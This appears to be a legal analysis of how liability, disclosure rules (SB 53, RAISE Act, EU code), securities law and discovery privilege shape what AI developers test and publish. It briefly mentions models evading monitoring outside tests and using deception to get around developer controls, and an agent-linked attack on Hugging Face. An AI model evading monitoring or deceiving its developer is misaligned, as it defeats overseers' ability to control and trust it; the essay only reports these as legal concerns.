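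The developer of a hosted chatbot can show every user a warning at almost no cost, so it will find it hard to argue that a warning was impractical. The developer of a downloadable model may not know who is running it, much as a carmaker may have trouble finding the owners of ten-year-old cars.

OpenAI's August 2025 post about long conversations was a warning of this kind, but it mainly reached people who read the company's blog. A message shown in the app after a few hundred exchanges would have reached the users in danger.

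### Why a warning seldom excuses an unsafe design

According to the Restatement's official comments, a warning is no substitute for a reasonably safe design. People miss warnings, forget them or take the risk anyway, so a manufacturer normally has to remove a danger if it can do so at reasonable cost. In *Uloth v. City Tank* (1978), a garbage truck's compacting panel cut off part of a worker's leg. Massachusetts's highest court held that a manufacturer cannot escape liability simply by warning of a serious injury that a slight change in design would prevent.

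In the medical example, a developer that could prevent $3 million in harm with a $1 million fix can't post a warning instead. If the only complete fix costs $5 million, a good warning matters much more, because it may be the best precaution the developer can reasonably afford.

This limits how much disclosure can protect a developer in cases like Raine. A prominent warning about long conversations would have weakened the failure-to-warn claims. But the family could still argue that OpenAI should have made ChatGPT end such conversations or alert someone, and the warning would help them prove that OpenAI knew of the risk.

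### Deception and the gap between knowledge and statements

Disclosure lowers liability more clearly under consumer protection law. Under the Federal Trade Commission's policy, which many states follow, a statement or omission is deceptive if it is likely to mislead reasonable consumers about something that matters to their decision. A company that knows from testing that its chatbot recommends dangerous doses, but advertises "medical advice you can trust", has deceived people. The same test results are much less damaging to the company if it advertises the chatbot as a way to prepare for a doctor's visit and says clearly that the doses may be wrong.

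The largest recent penalty of this kind was $375 million, in *New Mexico v. Meta*, a case the state's attorney general brought in 2023 under New Mexico's Unfair Practices Act. On March 24, 2026, the jury found Meta liable for endangering children as well as misleading consumers. The act allows at most $5,000 per violation, so a penalty of that size requires at least 75,000 violations.

According to Stanford Law School's commentary, jurors saw internal Meta documents and evidence from the state's own investigation, including Operation MetaPhile. The attorney general argued that Meta had deliberately designed its platforms in ways that addicted young users and connected them with predators. Internal warnings like these are especially damaging to a company's defense when it has been reassuring the public. If Meta had published them, the state would have had a much weaker claim that the company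 misled anyone. The state could still have sued over the danger to children, since publishing the warnings would not have removed it.

The Stanford Law School commentator's view that what a company built matters more than what it disclosed holds for defective design claims, but not for deception claims, which depend on what the company told people. A developer with a reasonably designed product could still lose a deception claim if it exaggerated the product's safety.

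Avoiding tests gives a developer little defense against a deception claim. New Mexico's Unfair Practices Act covers false statements that a company makes knowingly, but the state's courts also treat a falsehood as knowing if the company would have discovered it with reasonable diligence. The Federal Trade Commission doesn't have to prove intent, and it requires advertisers to have a reasonable basis for factual claims before they make them. A developer that wants to call its chatbot safe for teenagers therefore needs test records to support the claim.

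The disclosure also has to reach the people who saw the advertisement. Regulators have long held that fine print cannot cure a misleading headline, and a failure rate deep in a system card is even further from the advertisement. This is one reason Florida can quote OpenAI's technical reports and still sue it for deceptive advertising, seeking up to $10,000 per violation (PPC Land, 2026).

### Statements to investors

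Investors can sue over safety statements even if the product never injured them. Under Rule 10b-5, the main federal rule against securities fraud, they must show that the company intentionally or recklessly made a materially misleading statement and that they lost money as a result. Two cases from the Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court that covers California, show how a list of possible risks can mislead.

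In 2018, Google discovered that a flaw in its Google+ social network had exposed users' private data to outside apps for about three years. Its legal and policy staff warned executives in a memo that disclosure would probably draw regulatory scrutiny. Google kept the flaw secret, and its parent company, Alphabet, told investors in two quarterly reports that its risk factors had not materially changed. Those risk factors described privacy failures as possible future events. In *In re Alphabet* (2021), the Ninth Circuit allowed an investor lawsuit to proceed because a warning that something could happen can mislead readers if it already has. Alphabet later agreed to pay $350 million to settle.

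*In re Facebook* (2023) went further. Facebook had warned investors that improper access to user data could harm its business when it already knew that Cambridge Analytica, a political consulting firm, had improperly obtained data on its users. Facebook argued that it had no reason at the time to think its business had suffered. The court held that investors could still sue because the warning implied that no such misuse had occurred. The Supreme Court agreed to review the decision but dismissed the case in November 2024 without deciding it. Other federal appeals courts have been less willing to treat risk warnings as misleading, so the result could differ outside the western United States.

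An AI developer makes the same mistake if it tells investors that its models "could" evade monitoring when its testers have already seen them do so outside a test. The statement is accurate but misleading. Disclosing that this has happened, and how often, would remove most of the problem. The memo in the Alphabet case was so damaging because it showed that the company knew about the flaw and chose to hide it. If Alphabet had disclosed the flaw, the memo would have shown only routine legal work.

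Anthropic listed its shares in November 2026, which increases its exposure under Section 11 of the Securities Act. People who bought shares in an offering can sue under that section if the registration statement contained a materially false or misleading statement. They don't have to prove that the company intended to deceive them, and the company cannot defend itself by showing that it was careful. Suppose a developer sells 100 million shares at $50, and the price falls to $40 when investors learn that a failure described in the registration statement as possible had already happened. If that news caused the entire fall, the company could owe up to $1 billion.

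Second, Rule 10b-5 applies to statements outside securities filings. Once a company has publicly traded shares, investors can argue that a system card, blog post or interview affected the price, and thousands of them can sue together. Lawyers will compare Anthropic's documents with one another. Anthropic has raised its estimate of catastrophic risk in one system card. If a future card raises it again while its filings stay the same, investors may ask which document was out of date. A federal statute protects some forecasts from these suits, but not forecasts in an initial public offering.

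Candor doesn't always lower liability under securities law, though. In *Macquarie Infrastructure v. Moab Partners* (2024), the Supreme Court held that pure silence does not violate the part of Rule 10b-5 that covers misleading statements. The Ninth Circuit also rejected claims over vaguer statements in the Alphabet case, treating them as corporate aspirations that no investor would rely on. A company's lawyers could reasonably conclude that it is safe to give a complete, detailed account or to say only "we take safety seriously," but risky to give details and leave out the bad ones.

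### What California and New York require

In 2024, California's governor, Gavin Newsom, vetoed SB 1047, an AI safety bill, and asked a group of academics for advice. The resulting *California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (Bommasani, Singer and colleagues, 2025) recommended public disclosure, reporting of harmful events, protection for whistleblowers and safe harbors for outside testers. Newsom signed a less strict bill, SB 53, on September 29, 2025, and it took effect on January 1, 2026, according to the law firm Goodwin (2025). SB 53 adopted much of the report's approach but contains no safe harbor for outside testers.

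New York's RAISE Act now closely follows SB 53. Governor Kathy Hochul signed the original in December 2025 and, on March 27, 2026, a rewritten version that takes effect on January 1, 2027 (law firm DWT, *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers*, 2026). The RAISE Act and SB 53 both cover models trained with more than 10<sup>26</sup> computing operations, and their strictest requirements apply to developers with more than $500 million in yearly revenue.

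The text of SB 53, which AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025) reproduces, requires three main kinds of document from these large developers.

- A framework, which the company must publish, follow and review every year, describes how it assesses and reduces catastrophic risks.
- A release report, due by the launch of each new or substantially changed model, summarizes the company's assessments of catastrophic risk, their results and the role of outside testers. A system card can serve as this report.
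- An incident report goes to the state's Office of Emergency Services within 15 days of discovery. If there is an imminent danger of death or serious injury, the company has 24 hours to tell an appropriate authority.

Large developers must also send the state confidential summaries, normally every three months, of any assessments they have made of the catastrophic risks from using models internally.

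Both states define catastrophic risk narrowly, as a foreseeable and material risk that a model will contribute to killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident involving weapons of mass destruction, certain autonomous crimes or loss of control. The dosage failure and the mental health tests in OpenAI's Astra card are outside this definition. A developer whose lawyers worried about suits like the Raine family's could drop the mental health scores from its next card without breaking SB 53 or the RAISE Act.

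The list of reportable incidents is also short. It includes harm from a catastrophic risk, a loss of control that injures someone, and a model's use of deception to get around its developer's controls in a way that materially increases catastrophic risk. The July attack on Hugging Face is not known to have injured anyone or caused a billion dollars in damage, so it would probably qualify only if OpenAI's agents used deception of that kind.

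The New York State Senate's *S. 8828* gives a developer 72 hours to report an incident, starting when the developer determines that it has occurred or learns enough to reasonably believe that it has. Delaying an investigation therefore doesn't postpone the deadline for long. The first report will often contain mistakes, which the developer can correct in an amended report, but a plaintiff who obtains both versions can compare them.

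Both laws prohibit materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk, except those that the company made in good faith and that were reasonable in the circumstances. A California State Assembly analysis shows that legislators amended the California bill to add this exception and cut the maximum penalty from $10 million to $1 million. Records of tests and internal discussions would help a company use the exception, because they show what it believed and why.

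Only the state attorney general can seek penalties, which are at most $1 million per violation in California, and $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones in New York. These amounts are small for companies of this size, but the attorney general can also seek them when a company doesn't follow its own framework, so a company that promises more has more ways to break the law. In February, Fortune (2026) reported that a watchdog group had accused OpenAI of violating SB 53 by releasing its coding model GPT-5.3-Codex in breach of its own safety commitments. OpenAI said it was confident that it had complied. Other developers' lawyers may have concluded from the accusation that their companies should make fewer specific commitments.

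Neither law has a provision that keeps an incident report from being treated as an admission, and both preserve people's existing rights to sue. They exempt incident reports from public records requests, so a journalist or a plaintiff's lawyer can't get one from the agency that way. But the exemption is not a legal privilege, and a plaintiff can still request the company's own copy in a lawsuit. The agencies may also share reports with other parts of government, and New York's agency must consider sending them to the attorney general. Companies can redact published documents to protect trade secrets or security, but must keep the unredacted material for five years.

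SB 53 could also affect punitive damages, which California allows against a company only if senior people were involved. Large developers must give employees who manage serious safety risks an anonymous way to report dangers. At least once a quarter, they must share those reports and the company's responses with all officers and directors not accused of wrongdoing. Warnings that might once have stayed with the test team will now often reach senior people.

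The federal government may challenge both laws. An executive order from President Trump directs agencies to contest state AI laws that conflict with a "minimally burdensome" national standard, and DWT considers these two laws prime targets.

### What the European code requires

The EU's AI Act sets binding rules for general-purpose models, and a voluntary code describes one way to comply with them. The rules took effect on August 2, 2025, and the European Commission can enforce them from August 2, 2026, according to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Overview of the Code of Practice* (2025). The act allows fines of up to 3% of a developer's worldwide annual revenue or €15 million, whichever is higher, so a company with $20 billion in revenue could be fined up to $600 million.

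Developers that sign the safety chapter of the European Commission's *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (2025) agree to write a safety framework and a report on each model with systemic risk, and to give them to the EU's AI Office. They publish only summaries of these documents, and only where this is necessary to assess or reduce systemic risks.

| | California SB 53 | New York RAISE Act | EU code and AI Act |
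|---|---|---|---|
| In force | January 1, 2026 | January 1, 2027 | August 2, 2025, with enforcement from August 2, 2026 |
| Ordinary deadline for incident reports | 15 days | 72 hours | 2 to 15 days, depending on the harm |
| Maximum penalty | $1 million per violation | $1 million, then $3 million | 3% of worldwide revenue or €15 million, whichever is higher |
| False statements | Prohibited, with a good-faith exception | Prohibited, with a good-faith exception | Fines for misleading answers to the Commission's requests |
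| Confidentiality of incident reports | Exempt from public records requests | Exempt from public records requests | Officials must protect confidential information |
| Is a report an admission? | No rule | No rule | "Not an admission of wrongdoing" |

The European code covers ordinary injuries as well as catastrophes. After learning of its model's involvement, a company has 10 days to report a person's death and 15 days to report serious harm to someone's physical or mental health. It must report even if it only suspects that the model led to the harm, as long as that is reasonably likely. It has five days to report a serious cyberattack, such as the one on Hugging Face.

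The company eventually has to explain the root cause, including the model's outputs, the inputs that produced them, any safeguards that failed and any related pattern of near misses. An injured person's lawyer would want this information, which may be why the code states that a report is not an admission of wrongdoing. That statement is in a recital, an introductory clause, and the code is not legislation. *Serious incident reporting under the EU AI Act*, a note by the law firm act legal, states that the principle may not hold in practice. Even if it does, a court could still use the facts in the report to find the product defective.

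The California law and the European code both let companies decide much of the detail in their disclosures. Charnock, Moreno and colleagues (2026), in *What Should Frontier AI Developers Disclose About Internal Deployments?*, note that neither specifies what developers should disclose about the models they use internally. They suggest giving the public broad summaries and sharing sensitive details with regulators or trusted outsiders. They also acknowledge that a company may attract scrutiny if it reports that its models work with little human oversight, and that confidentiality can't fully prevent this. A vague summary may satisfy the rules and give a plaintiff little to quote, but it also gives regulators less information.

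### Does thorough documentation reduce liability?

Kierans, Rittichier and colleagues (2025) argue in *Catastrophic Liability* that developers would lower their liability by documenting much more. They draw on nuclear energy, aviation software, healthcare and cybersecurity, and conclude that transparency reduces liability for responsible developers and helps outsiders check what the companies are doing.

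Kierans and colleagues' best evidence comes from nuclear energy. They cite 2021 research in which Decker and Rauhut consulted judges, attorneys and insurers about a template for good governance at nuclear companies. These experts agreed that thorough governance records could significantly reduce liability and make it easier to get insurance and financing. Their opinion is valuable because people like them decide cases and set premiums. But as Kierans and colleagues describe it, the research didn't compare court outcomes for companies with good and bad records. US law also limits the nuclear industry's liability for an accident, while an AI developer that documents a failure has no such limit.

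Aviation software has to meet the DO-178C standard, which requires documentation throughout development and lets regulators audit it. Kierans and colleagues argue that this has reduced uncertainty about liability and helped the industry innovate, though they cite no verdicts or settlements. A manufacturer can tell a jury that its software met a detailed standard that regulators recognize, but no equivalent standard exists yet for a chatbot that answers medical questions.

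In healthcare, disclosure may even raise a developer's liability. When a doctor uses an AI system and a patient is hurt, courts often struggle to determine whether the doctor or the system made the mistake. Better documentation would help settle this. That benefits the developer if the doctor was at fault, but if the model was at fault, the records help the patient prove it, so a developer with a faulty model is better off, at least in court, when the cause is unclear.

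In cybersecurity, researchers and companies often agree to keep a flaw private until the company has fixed it, so disclosure does less harm. Kierans and colleagues recognize that this works less well for general-purpose models, because removing a dangerous ability can require full retraining. An AI developer may therefore have to disclose a failure that it can't yet fix.

Their legal argument starts with *The T.J. Hooper*, a 1932 case in which Judge Hand held tugboat owners responsible for lacking working radios even though few tugs carried them. A court can thus require more care than an industry usually takes. Kierans and colleagues infer that courts could use the voluntary AI Risk Management Framework from NIST, the US standards agency, as evidence of reasonable care. The European code could serve a similar purpose. CSET, a research center at Georgetown University, describes it as a minimum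 standard that may shape expectations worldwide.

A developer that can prove it followed a respected standard, such as NIST's framework, should find it easier to defend against a negligence claim. But courts don't have to accept the framework as the test of reasonable care, and a developer can follow it and still lose. NIST's guidance can also count against developers that publish. It recommends a plan for halting development if a system becomes unacceptably dangerous, and Kierans and colleagues argue that companies that acknowledge catastrophic risks but have no such plan may already be negligent. If they are right, a company with no plan would have been legally safer never discussing those risks in public.

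The claim also depends heavily on the word "responsible." Records help a company that found a failure and fixed it, but a company must decide whether to test before it knows what it will find. If testing finds a serious failure with no affordable fix, the records may help the patient more than the company, even if the company acted responsibly.

Kierans and colleagues also recommend a federal certification program that would cap liability for companies that meet its standards. They present the cap as an incentive to document thoroughly, which suggests that the protection good records offer under current law may not be enough of an incentive.

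## Discovery, privilege and internal test reports

Developers publish only part of what they record about their models. Suppose the developer in the medical example left the dosage failure out of its system card and gave the rate of 1 in 50,000 only in an internal report. If the patient sues, the patient's lawyers can probably still get the report and show it to a jury. The developer could try to withhold the report by arguing that it was written to get legal advice or prepare for a lawsuit, but companies that made this argument about similar reports have usually lost.

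### How an unpublished report reaches a jury

In federal court, the patient's lawyers can request documents, question employees, and require the company to choose a witness to testify on its behalf about subjects the lawyers list, such as its tests of medical advice. The company must prepare that witness, so it can't send someone who knows nothing about the report. If the company refuses to hand something over, the lawyers can ask the judge to order the company to do so. State courts have similar procedures, and the EU's product liability directive gives European courts a narrower version.

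A subpoena extends discovery to people and companies outside the lawsuit. The patient's lawyers could subpoena an outside red team for its copy of the findings, or question a tester who has left the company.

Federal agencies, like state attorneys general, can demand documents before they sue. In October 2026, the Federal Trade Commission confirmed that it had subpoenaed Anthropic and OpenAI over possible consumer protection violations. CBS News reported that the agency wanted documents on safety incidents, safeguards and privacy policies, and Axios reported later that month that the agency had also demanded testimony from Anthropic executives. The patient has no automatic right to see what the agency collects, but the patient's lawyers can ask the company for the relevant documents it handed over. If a company voluntarily gives an agency a privileged document, it usually can't withhold that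 document from private plaintiffs. The Ninth Circuit held this in *In re Pacific Pictures* (2012), even though the government had agreed to keep the documents confidential.

The developer must preserve the report once it reasonably expects a lawsuit. A general awareness that people sue chatbot companies would probably not trigger this duty, but a letter from the patient's lawyer would. *An Attorney-Client Communication Advising Spoliation is Not Privileged* (Berman, 2026) discusses the federal rule on lost electronic records. Under that rule, a judge can impose sanctions only if the developer failed to take reasonable steps to keep the record and nobody can restore or replace it. Carelessness leads to milder measures, but if the judge finds that the developer meant to keep the evidence from the patient, the judge can tell jurors to presume that the record was unfavorable to the developer,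 or even enter judgment for the patient.

Once the patient's lawyers have the report, they can usually show it to the jury as the company's own statement. Under Federal Rule of Evidence 801(d)(2), even a junior tester's chat message that "someone is going to get hurt" can qualify if it concerned the tester's job, whether or not any manager agreed.

California's state courts are stricter and generally treat a statement as the company's own only if the speaker had authority to speak for the company, which usually means the speaker was senior. The patient could still offer the tester's message to show that the company had received a warning, whether or not the warning was correct. The patient could offer an outside red team's report for the same purpose. The judge can exclude any of this evidence if the risk of unfair prejudice substantially outweighs its value as proof.

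### Fixes made after an injury

If the developer adds a dosage filter two months after the patient's injury, Federal Rule of Evidence 407 bars the patient from using the filter to prove negligence, a defect or the need for a warning. The rule is meant to stop companies from delaying repairs for fear that a jury will treat them as admissions of fault. But if the developer claims that no filter could have worked, one of the rule's exceptions lets the patient show that the developer later built one.

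Rule 407 usually doesn't cover the investigation that led to the fix. In *Rocky Mountain Helicopters v. Bell Helicopters* (1986), a manufacturer had stress-tested a part after a crash, and a federal appeals court held that the rule did not exclude the test. A test only identifies a problem that the company still has to address. So the jury might see the developer's analysis of why the model recommended the dangerous dose without hearing about the filter.

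The rule also covers only measures taken after the injury in the case. Chatbot developers change their models often, and a fix that follows one user's injury may come before another's. The second user can then offer the fix as evidence that the company already knew about the problem.

California's version of the rule applies to negligence claims but not to strict liability claims, such as one over a defective design. In *Ault v. International Harvester* (1974), a vehicle's maker had switched from an aluminum gearbox to an iron one after an accident, and the California Supreme Court let the plaintiff use the change to prove a defect. The court assumed that a mass producer would not risk further injuries and lawsuits by holding back an improvement just because a plaintiff might mention it in court. Rule 407 rests on the assumption that some companies would.

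If the California court hearing the Raine family's suit treats ChatGPT as a product, the family could use OpenAI's later safeguards for long conversations as evidence of a design defect. A federal court hearing the same claim would usually bar that use under Rule 407.

### The privilege for self-critical analysis

Companies have also asked courts to protect candid internal reviews simply because candor is useful. The idea goes back to *Bredice v. Doctors Hospital* (1970), in which a federal judge in Washington, D.C. protected the minutes of hospital staff meetings about improving patient care. Most federal courts have declined to recognize this "self-critical analysis" privilege.

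In *Dowling v. American Hawaii Cruises* (1992), an injured seaman asked for the minutes of safety meetings held before his accident. The Ninth Circuit held that even if the privilege existed, it would not cover routine safety reviews. The court doubted that disclosure would often deter companies from carrying out these reviews, because they already have strong reasons to do so, including the wish to avoid lawsuits. The developer's dosage tests are also routine safety reviews.

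A California appeals court rejected the self-critical analysis privilege in *Cloud v. Superior Court* (1996) because only the state legislature can create new privileges. Legislatures have created privileges in some fields, such as hospital peer review, but SB 53 and the RAISE Act do not create one for AI testing.

### What lawyers' privileges cover

Attorney-client privilege protects confidential communications between a client and a lawyer for the purpose of legal advice. In *Upjohn v. United States* (1981), the Supreme Court held that it can cover what ordinary employees tell a company's lawyers. Work-product protection covers documents that a company or its lawyers prepare because they expect litigation. This protection is weaker, because an opponent may be able to obtain a document if they badly need the facts in it and can't get them elsewhere. In *Guo Wengui v. Clark Hill, PLC* (2021),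 Judge James Boasberg contrasted this with attorney-client privilege, which is absolute where it applies. A company that claims either protection has to prove that it applies.

Neither protects facts. Opposing lawyers can question employees about a system's capabilities even if the employees learned of them only from a privileged report, as Eichen, Leong and Chuks-Okeke point out in *Applying legal privilege protection for red teaming, assessing generative AI systems*, an article for the IAPP, an association of privacy professionals. The patient's lawyers could therefore ask how often the model recommends dangerous doses. Privilege might keep the report's wording and the lawyers' opinion of it from the jury, but the jury could still learn the failure rate.

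An employee also can't make an existing document privileged by sending it to a lawyer. *Your AI Prompts Aren't 'Thinking.'* (Cox and Dabdoub, 2026) describes *United States v. Heppner* (2026), in which a federal judge refused to protect material that a fraud defendant had prepared with Claude and then sent to his lawyers. One reason was that Claude's privacy policy included no promise of confidentiality. An engineer who pastes test results into a public chatbot and asks how much the company might have to pay could create a similarly unprotected record.

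### Running red-team tests through lawyers

Eichen and colleagues suggest running two separate sets of tests. One team checks how well the model works, and its reports are ordinary business records. A second team, preferably hired and directed by outside lawyers, looks for outputs that could break particular laws. The second team's contract should state that the purpose is legal advice, its reports should connect each finding to a legal risk, and the company should share the reports only with employees who are dealing with those risks.

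They also warn that disclosing a summary of the lawyers' tests could waive privilege for the rest, so the safest course is to give regulators and the public little or nothing from those tests. They offer "no guarantees," and no court had ruled on privilege for AI red-teaming when they wrote.

The advice is based on Keyes's (2015) ruling in *In re Target Corporation Customer Data Security Breach Litigation*, which let Target withhold a report on the theft of its customers' data. Experian was also able to withhold its report, but three other companies that tried something similar had to hand theirs over.

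| Company and year of ruling | How it handled the investigation | Did it have to produce the report? |
|---|---|---|
| Target, 2015 | One team worked for its lawyers, while a second found out what had happened for Target and the card brands | No |
| Experian, 2017 | Its lawyers received the full report, but its incident response team did not | No |
| Capital One, 2020 | Its lawyers took over a consultant it already used, and dozens of employees received the report | Yes |
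| Clark Hill, 2021 | Only the lawyers' consultant produced findings, which the firm shared with IT staff and the FBI | Yes |
| Rutter's, 2021 | Its lawyers hired a consultant to find out whether a breach had occurred | Yes |

Capital One signed a contract with the security firm Mandiant in 2015. Days after the bank confirmed its breach in July 2019, it signed a new agreement for the same services, this time "as directed by counsel." It paid Mandiant first from a retainer classed as a "business critical" expense and then from its cybersecurity budget, and later relabeled those payments as legal expenses. The judge in *In re Capital One Consumer Data Security Breach Litigation* (U.S. District Court for the Eastern District of Virginia) accepted that lawsuits were likely when Mandiant started work. But Capital One also had to show that Mandiant's report would have been substantially different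 without the prospect of lawsuits, and it failed to do so.

After hackers published a client's confidential information, the law firm Clark Hill argued that it had run two investigations, as Target did. Boasberg found no evidence that the firm's usual security vendor had produced any findings. To keep its knowledge privileged, the firm had also said in written answers that its understanding of the attack came "solely" from its outside lawyers and their consultants. Those answers helped prove that it had run no other investigation.

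Rutter's, a convenience store chain, lost its claim of work-product protection for a consultant's data breach investigation, partly because of its contract with the consultant. The U.S. District Court for the Middle District of Pennsylvania reasoned in *In re Rutter's Data Security Breach Litigation* (2021) that a company can't believe a breach will lead to a lawsuit before it knows whether a breach has happened. The executive who signed the contract had also testified that he wasn't contemplating lawsuits. Rutter's claim of attorney-client privilege failed too, according to Hunton's *Another Court Deems Forensic Investigation Report Neither Privileged Nor Work Product Protected* (2021). McGuireWoods' *Another Company Loses a Data Breach Investigation Work Product Claim* notes that only a handful of companies have won work-product protection for such investigations.

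An AI developer testing a model before launch is in a weaker position than any of these companies. Nobody has been hurt yet, so the developer usually has no particular lawsuit to prepare for, and it would test the model anyway to find out whether it works. California and the EU also require the largest developers to assess some risks, and the Rutter's judge held that a report prepared to meet a legal duty to notify people is not work product.

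Running two sets of tests may also keep little from plaintiffs. If both teams find the dosage failure, the patient can get the business team's report, just as the plaintiffs suing Target got the results of its ordinary investigation. If only the lawyers' team looks for dosage errors, the engineers may never hear about them. If the lawyers' report goes to the engineers with advice on a fix, it starts to look like the report Clark Hill had to produce, which contained pages of security recommendations.

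The approach suits narrower questions. A lawyer may need tests to judge whether a model's copies of song lyrics infringe copyright, or whether a hiring tool discriminates illegally. It also works better after an injury, when the developer's lawyers are preparing for a specific case and a separate team is fixing the product.

### Advice to change research

A court can also remove the privilege because of what the lawyers advised. In the District of Columbia's 2023 suit over harm to teenagers, Meta handed over four documents and then took them back, claiming privilege. They contained messages Meta researchers exchanged in 2022 and 2023, after related federal suits against the company had begun. According to Judge Yvonne Williams, in *District of Columbia v. Meta Platforms, Inc.*, Meta's lawyers had advised the researchers to "remove," "block" or "limit" parts of their research. Two of the documents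 described advice to take out findings about teenagers' vulnerability because government investigators could use them.

Privilege doesn't cover advice that a client uses to commit a crime or fraud, and courts in the District extend this exception to some other serious misconduct. In October 2025, Judge Williams held that there was probable cause to believe Meta had used its lawyers' advice to obscure its liability, and ordered the company to produce the documents. Probable cause is a low standard of proof, and the judge did not decide whether Meta had done so.

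In January 2026, two California courts both reached the opposite result on the same documents. Berman explains that the federal judge relied on Meta still having the versions from before and after its lawyers' advice, including those of the Project Myst study that K.G.M.'s lawyers later used at trial. Nobody had destroyed evidence, so the advice stayed privileged, but Meta had to produce the earlier versions. The Los Angeles court held that lawyers may confidentially advise on the direction of research, how to describe it and whether to publish it, as long as nobody destroys the evidence or conceals it in litigation.

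In *Brief Amici Curiae of the Chamber of Commerce of the United States* (2026), the U.S. Chamber of Commerce and NetChoice asked the District's highest court to overturn Williams's order. They argue that lawyers routinely review drafts for loose wording, such as one employee's guess presented as the company's conclusion, and that under Williams's reasoning almost any advice on reducing legal risk could count as misconduct. That is a fair criticism of the word "obscure," which could describe much ordinary legal work. But correcting an overstatement makes a report more accurate, unlike removing a finding because investigators might use it.

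The DC Court of Appeals refused to intervene in July, according to MLex's *DC Court of Appeals denies Meta petition to keep documents confidential* (2026). It would have intervened only if the record "clearly and indisputably" ruled out Williams's conclusion, so it didn't have to decide whether it agreed with it.

In August, a federal judge in California took a simpler approach when Meta wanted to stop a former researcher, Jason Sattizahn, from testifying that its lawyers had pushed him to change his findings. Daily Journal's *Meta judge draws line between legal, business advice in privilege fight* (2026) reports that Chief Judge Yvonne Gonzalez Rogers regarded lawyers' comments on ongoing research as business advice, which privilege does not protect. Even if a lawyer's message was privileged, a witness might be able to describe what the research contained before the change. Gonzalez Rogers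 also doubted that Sattizahn's research, on virtual reality, was relevant to the case.

If a lawyer cuts the dosage failure from a draft system card, some courts may therefore let the patient see the lawyer's message, while others may not. The patient can probably get the earlier draft in any court. A jury that compares the draft with the published card can see what the company removed and may guess why.

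### Choosing between secrecy and a defense

OpenAI nearly lost its privilege in a copyright case. In 2018, an employee downloaded pirated books, which OpenAI used to train GPT-3 and GPT-3.5. It deleted the two datasets containing the books in mid-2022. After authors sued, OpenAI's lawyers wrote that it had deleted the datasets "due to their non-use," but the company later maintained that its reasons were privileged. In November 2025, a magistrate judge ordered OpenAI to hand over its lawyers' communications about the deletion. Bloomberg Government's *OpenAI Must Disclose Attorney Messages in Copyright Lawsuit* (2025) reported that the judge thought the communications could help show willful infringement, which increases damages.

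District Judge Sidney Stein (2026), in *In re OpenAI, Inc., Copyright Infringement Litigation*, reversed that order in February. OpenAI had not waived privilege by saying that nobody was using the data, because that statement revealed no legal advice. It also had not waived privilege by denying that it infringed copyright willfully. It would have waived privilege if it had told the jury that it honestly believed its conduct was legal, because the authors could then have asked what its lawyers had told it. OpenAI kept its messages private by promising not to make that argument.

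The ruling makes it somewhat safer to publish a system card. A developer that reports a failure rate from ordinary testing reveals no legal advice, and under Stein's reasoning it does not waive privilege for its lawyers' messages about that failure. Williams likewise rejected the argument that an executive's public comments about Meta's research had waived the company's privilege. Eichen and colleagues' warning about summaries still applies if the published figures come from the lawyers' own tests.

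The developer in the patient's case faces a choice similar to OpenAI's. If it runs its dosage tests through lawyers and keeps the results privileged, it can't then use the favorable results to persuade a jury that it was careful. In *Concord Music Group v. Anthropic* (2025), music publishers investigated how Claude responded to prompts and planned to use the results in court. The judge ordered them to produce all the prompts and outputs that their investigators and witnesses had used, including the unsuccessful attempts. Cox and Dabdoub quote the court's explanation: "If you're supplying the numerator, the other side is entitled to discover the denominator." If the developer's witness testifies that the model passed thousands of medical tests, the patient will want to see the tests it failed.

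Keeping test records privileged can do a developer more harm than good, because the records are often its best evidence of care. This is most likely when the developer fixed the problems it found. A developer that ignored them has more to gain from keeping the report secret.

### Reports that nobody writes

Lawyers can also protect a company by making sure it has little to produce in discovery. In *How Privilege Undermines Cybersecurity*, Schwarcz, Wolff and Woods (2023) studied how lawyers manage the response to cyberattacks. They interviewed companies' security teams, breach lawyers, forensic investigators, insurers and insurance brokers (Baker, 2022, *The Cyberlaw Podcast*).

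Schwarcz and colleagues found that lawyers often tell investigators not to recommend security improvements to the client, and limit which of the client's employees can see the findings. Many refuse to give insurers or regulators any written material, and lawyers increasingly tell investigators not to write a final report. The FAIR Institute's *Academic Study Uncovers How Legal Privilege Undermines Cybersecurity* notes that the study also found lawyers influencing routine risk assessments before any attack. Schwarcz and colleagues conclude that lawyers often weaken the long-term security of their clients and of society.

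These habits make sense given the court rulings. Clark Hill's report contained recommendations and Capital One's went to dozens of employees, and both facts counted against the companies. A lawyer who wants to avoid the same result will ask for a report with no recommendations and few readers. Such a report is of little use to the people who have to prevent the next attack.

Interviews can show that these practices exist and why lawyers adopt them, but they can't establish how often a missing report led to another breach. Insurers and investigators also have their own reasons to want fuller reports. The findings apply only partly to AI. A breach investigation is usually a single project that lawyers can control from the start, whereas a developer's engineers test models constantly and need the results to do their jobs. Lawyers could more easily control a special investigation after a user's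 death, when the lack of a written report might matter most to other users.

Insurers may push developers to document failures. *Underwriting the Agent Economy* (Trout, Koyejo and colleagues, 2026) recommends that insurers encourage or require a structured forensic report before they settle a major AI claim. If the report were required, a developer would have to write down what went wrong to get paid. It would then have trouble claiming that it wrote the report only for its lawyers, so the next injured user might be able to obtain it in discovery.

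## Whether fear of liability changes what companies test, write and publish

Schwarcz and colleagues found that lawyers often tell investigators not to write a final report after a cyberattack. It is harder to find out whether AI developers hold back in a similar way, because outsiders can't see which tests a developer skipped or which paragraphs it deleted. Economic theory can at least identify the failures a company would rather not know about. Evidence of what companies do comes from leaks, investigations and counts of published documents, and most of it has more than one explanation.

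### When a company gains by not knowing

*Liability and the Incentive to Obtain Information about Risk* (Shavell, 1992) considers a company that can pay to learn how dangerous its activity is before deciding how careful to be. According to the summary in *Liability, Insurance and the Incentive to Obtain Information About Risk* (Bajtelsmit and Thistle, 2014), strict liability gives the company the right incentive to learn. Under strict liability, the company pays for the harm it causes no matter how careful it was, so a test report can't make it liable and can only help it choose better precautions.

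Shavell found that the result under negligence depends on what the court considers. If it looks only at whether the company took sensible precautions given what it knew, the company can lower the standard by knowing less. If the court also asks whether the company should have investigated, as in *Borel*, ignorance helps less. Louis Kaplow and Shavell argued in another 1992 paper that negligence can make companies investigate too much. A company that meets the standard of care pays nothing for the injuries that still happen, so learning exactly what the standard requires can be worth more to the company than to society.

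These results apply to courts that make no mistakes. Bajtelsmit and Thistle, for example, assume that a court can always verify how careful the company was. In a real lawsuit, the injured person has to prove the company was careless, often with the company's own documents.

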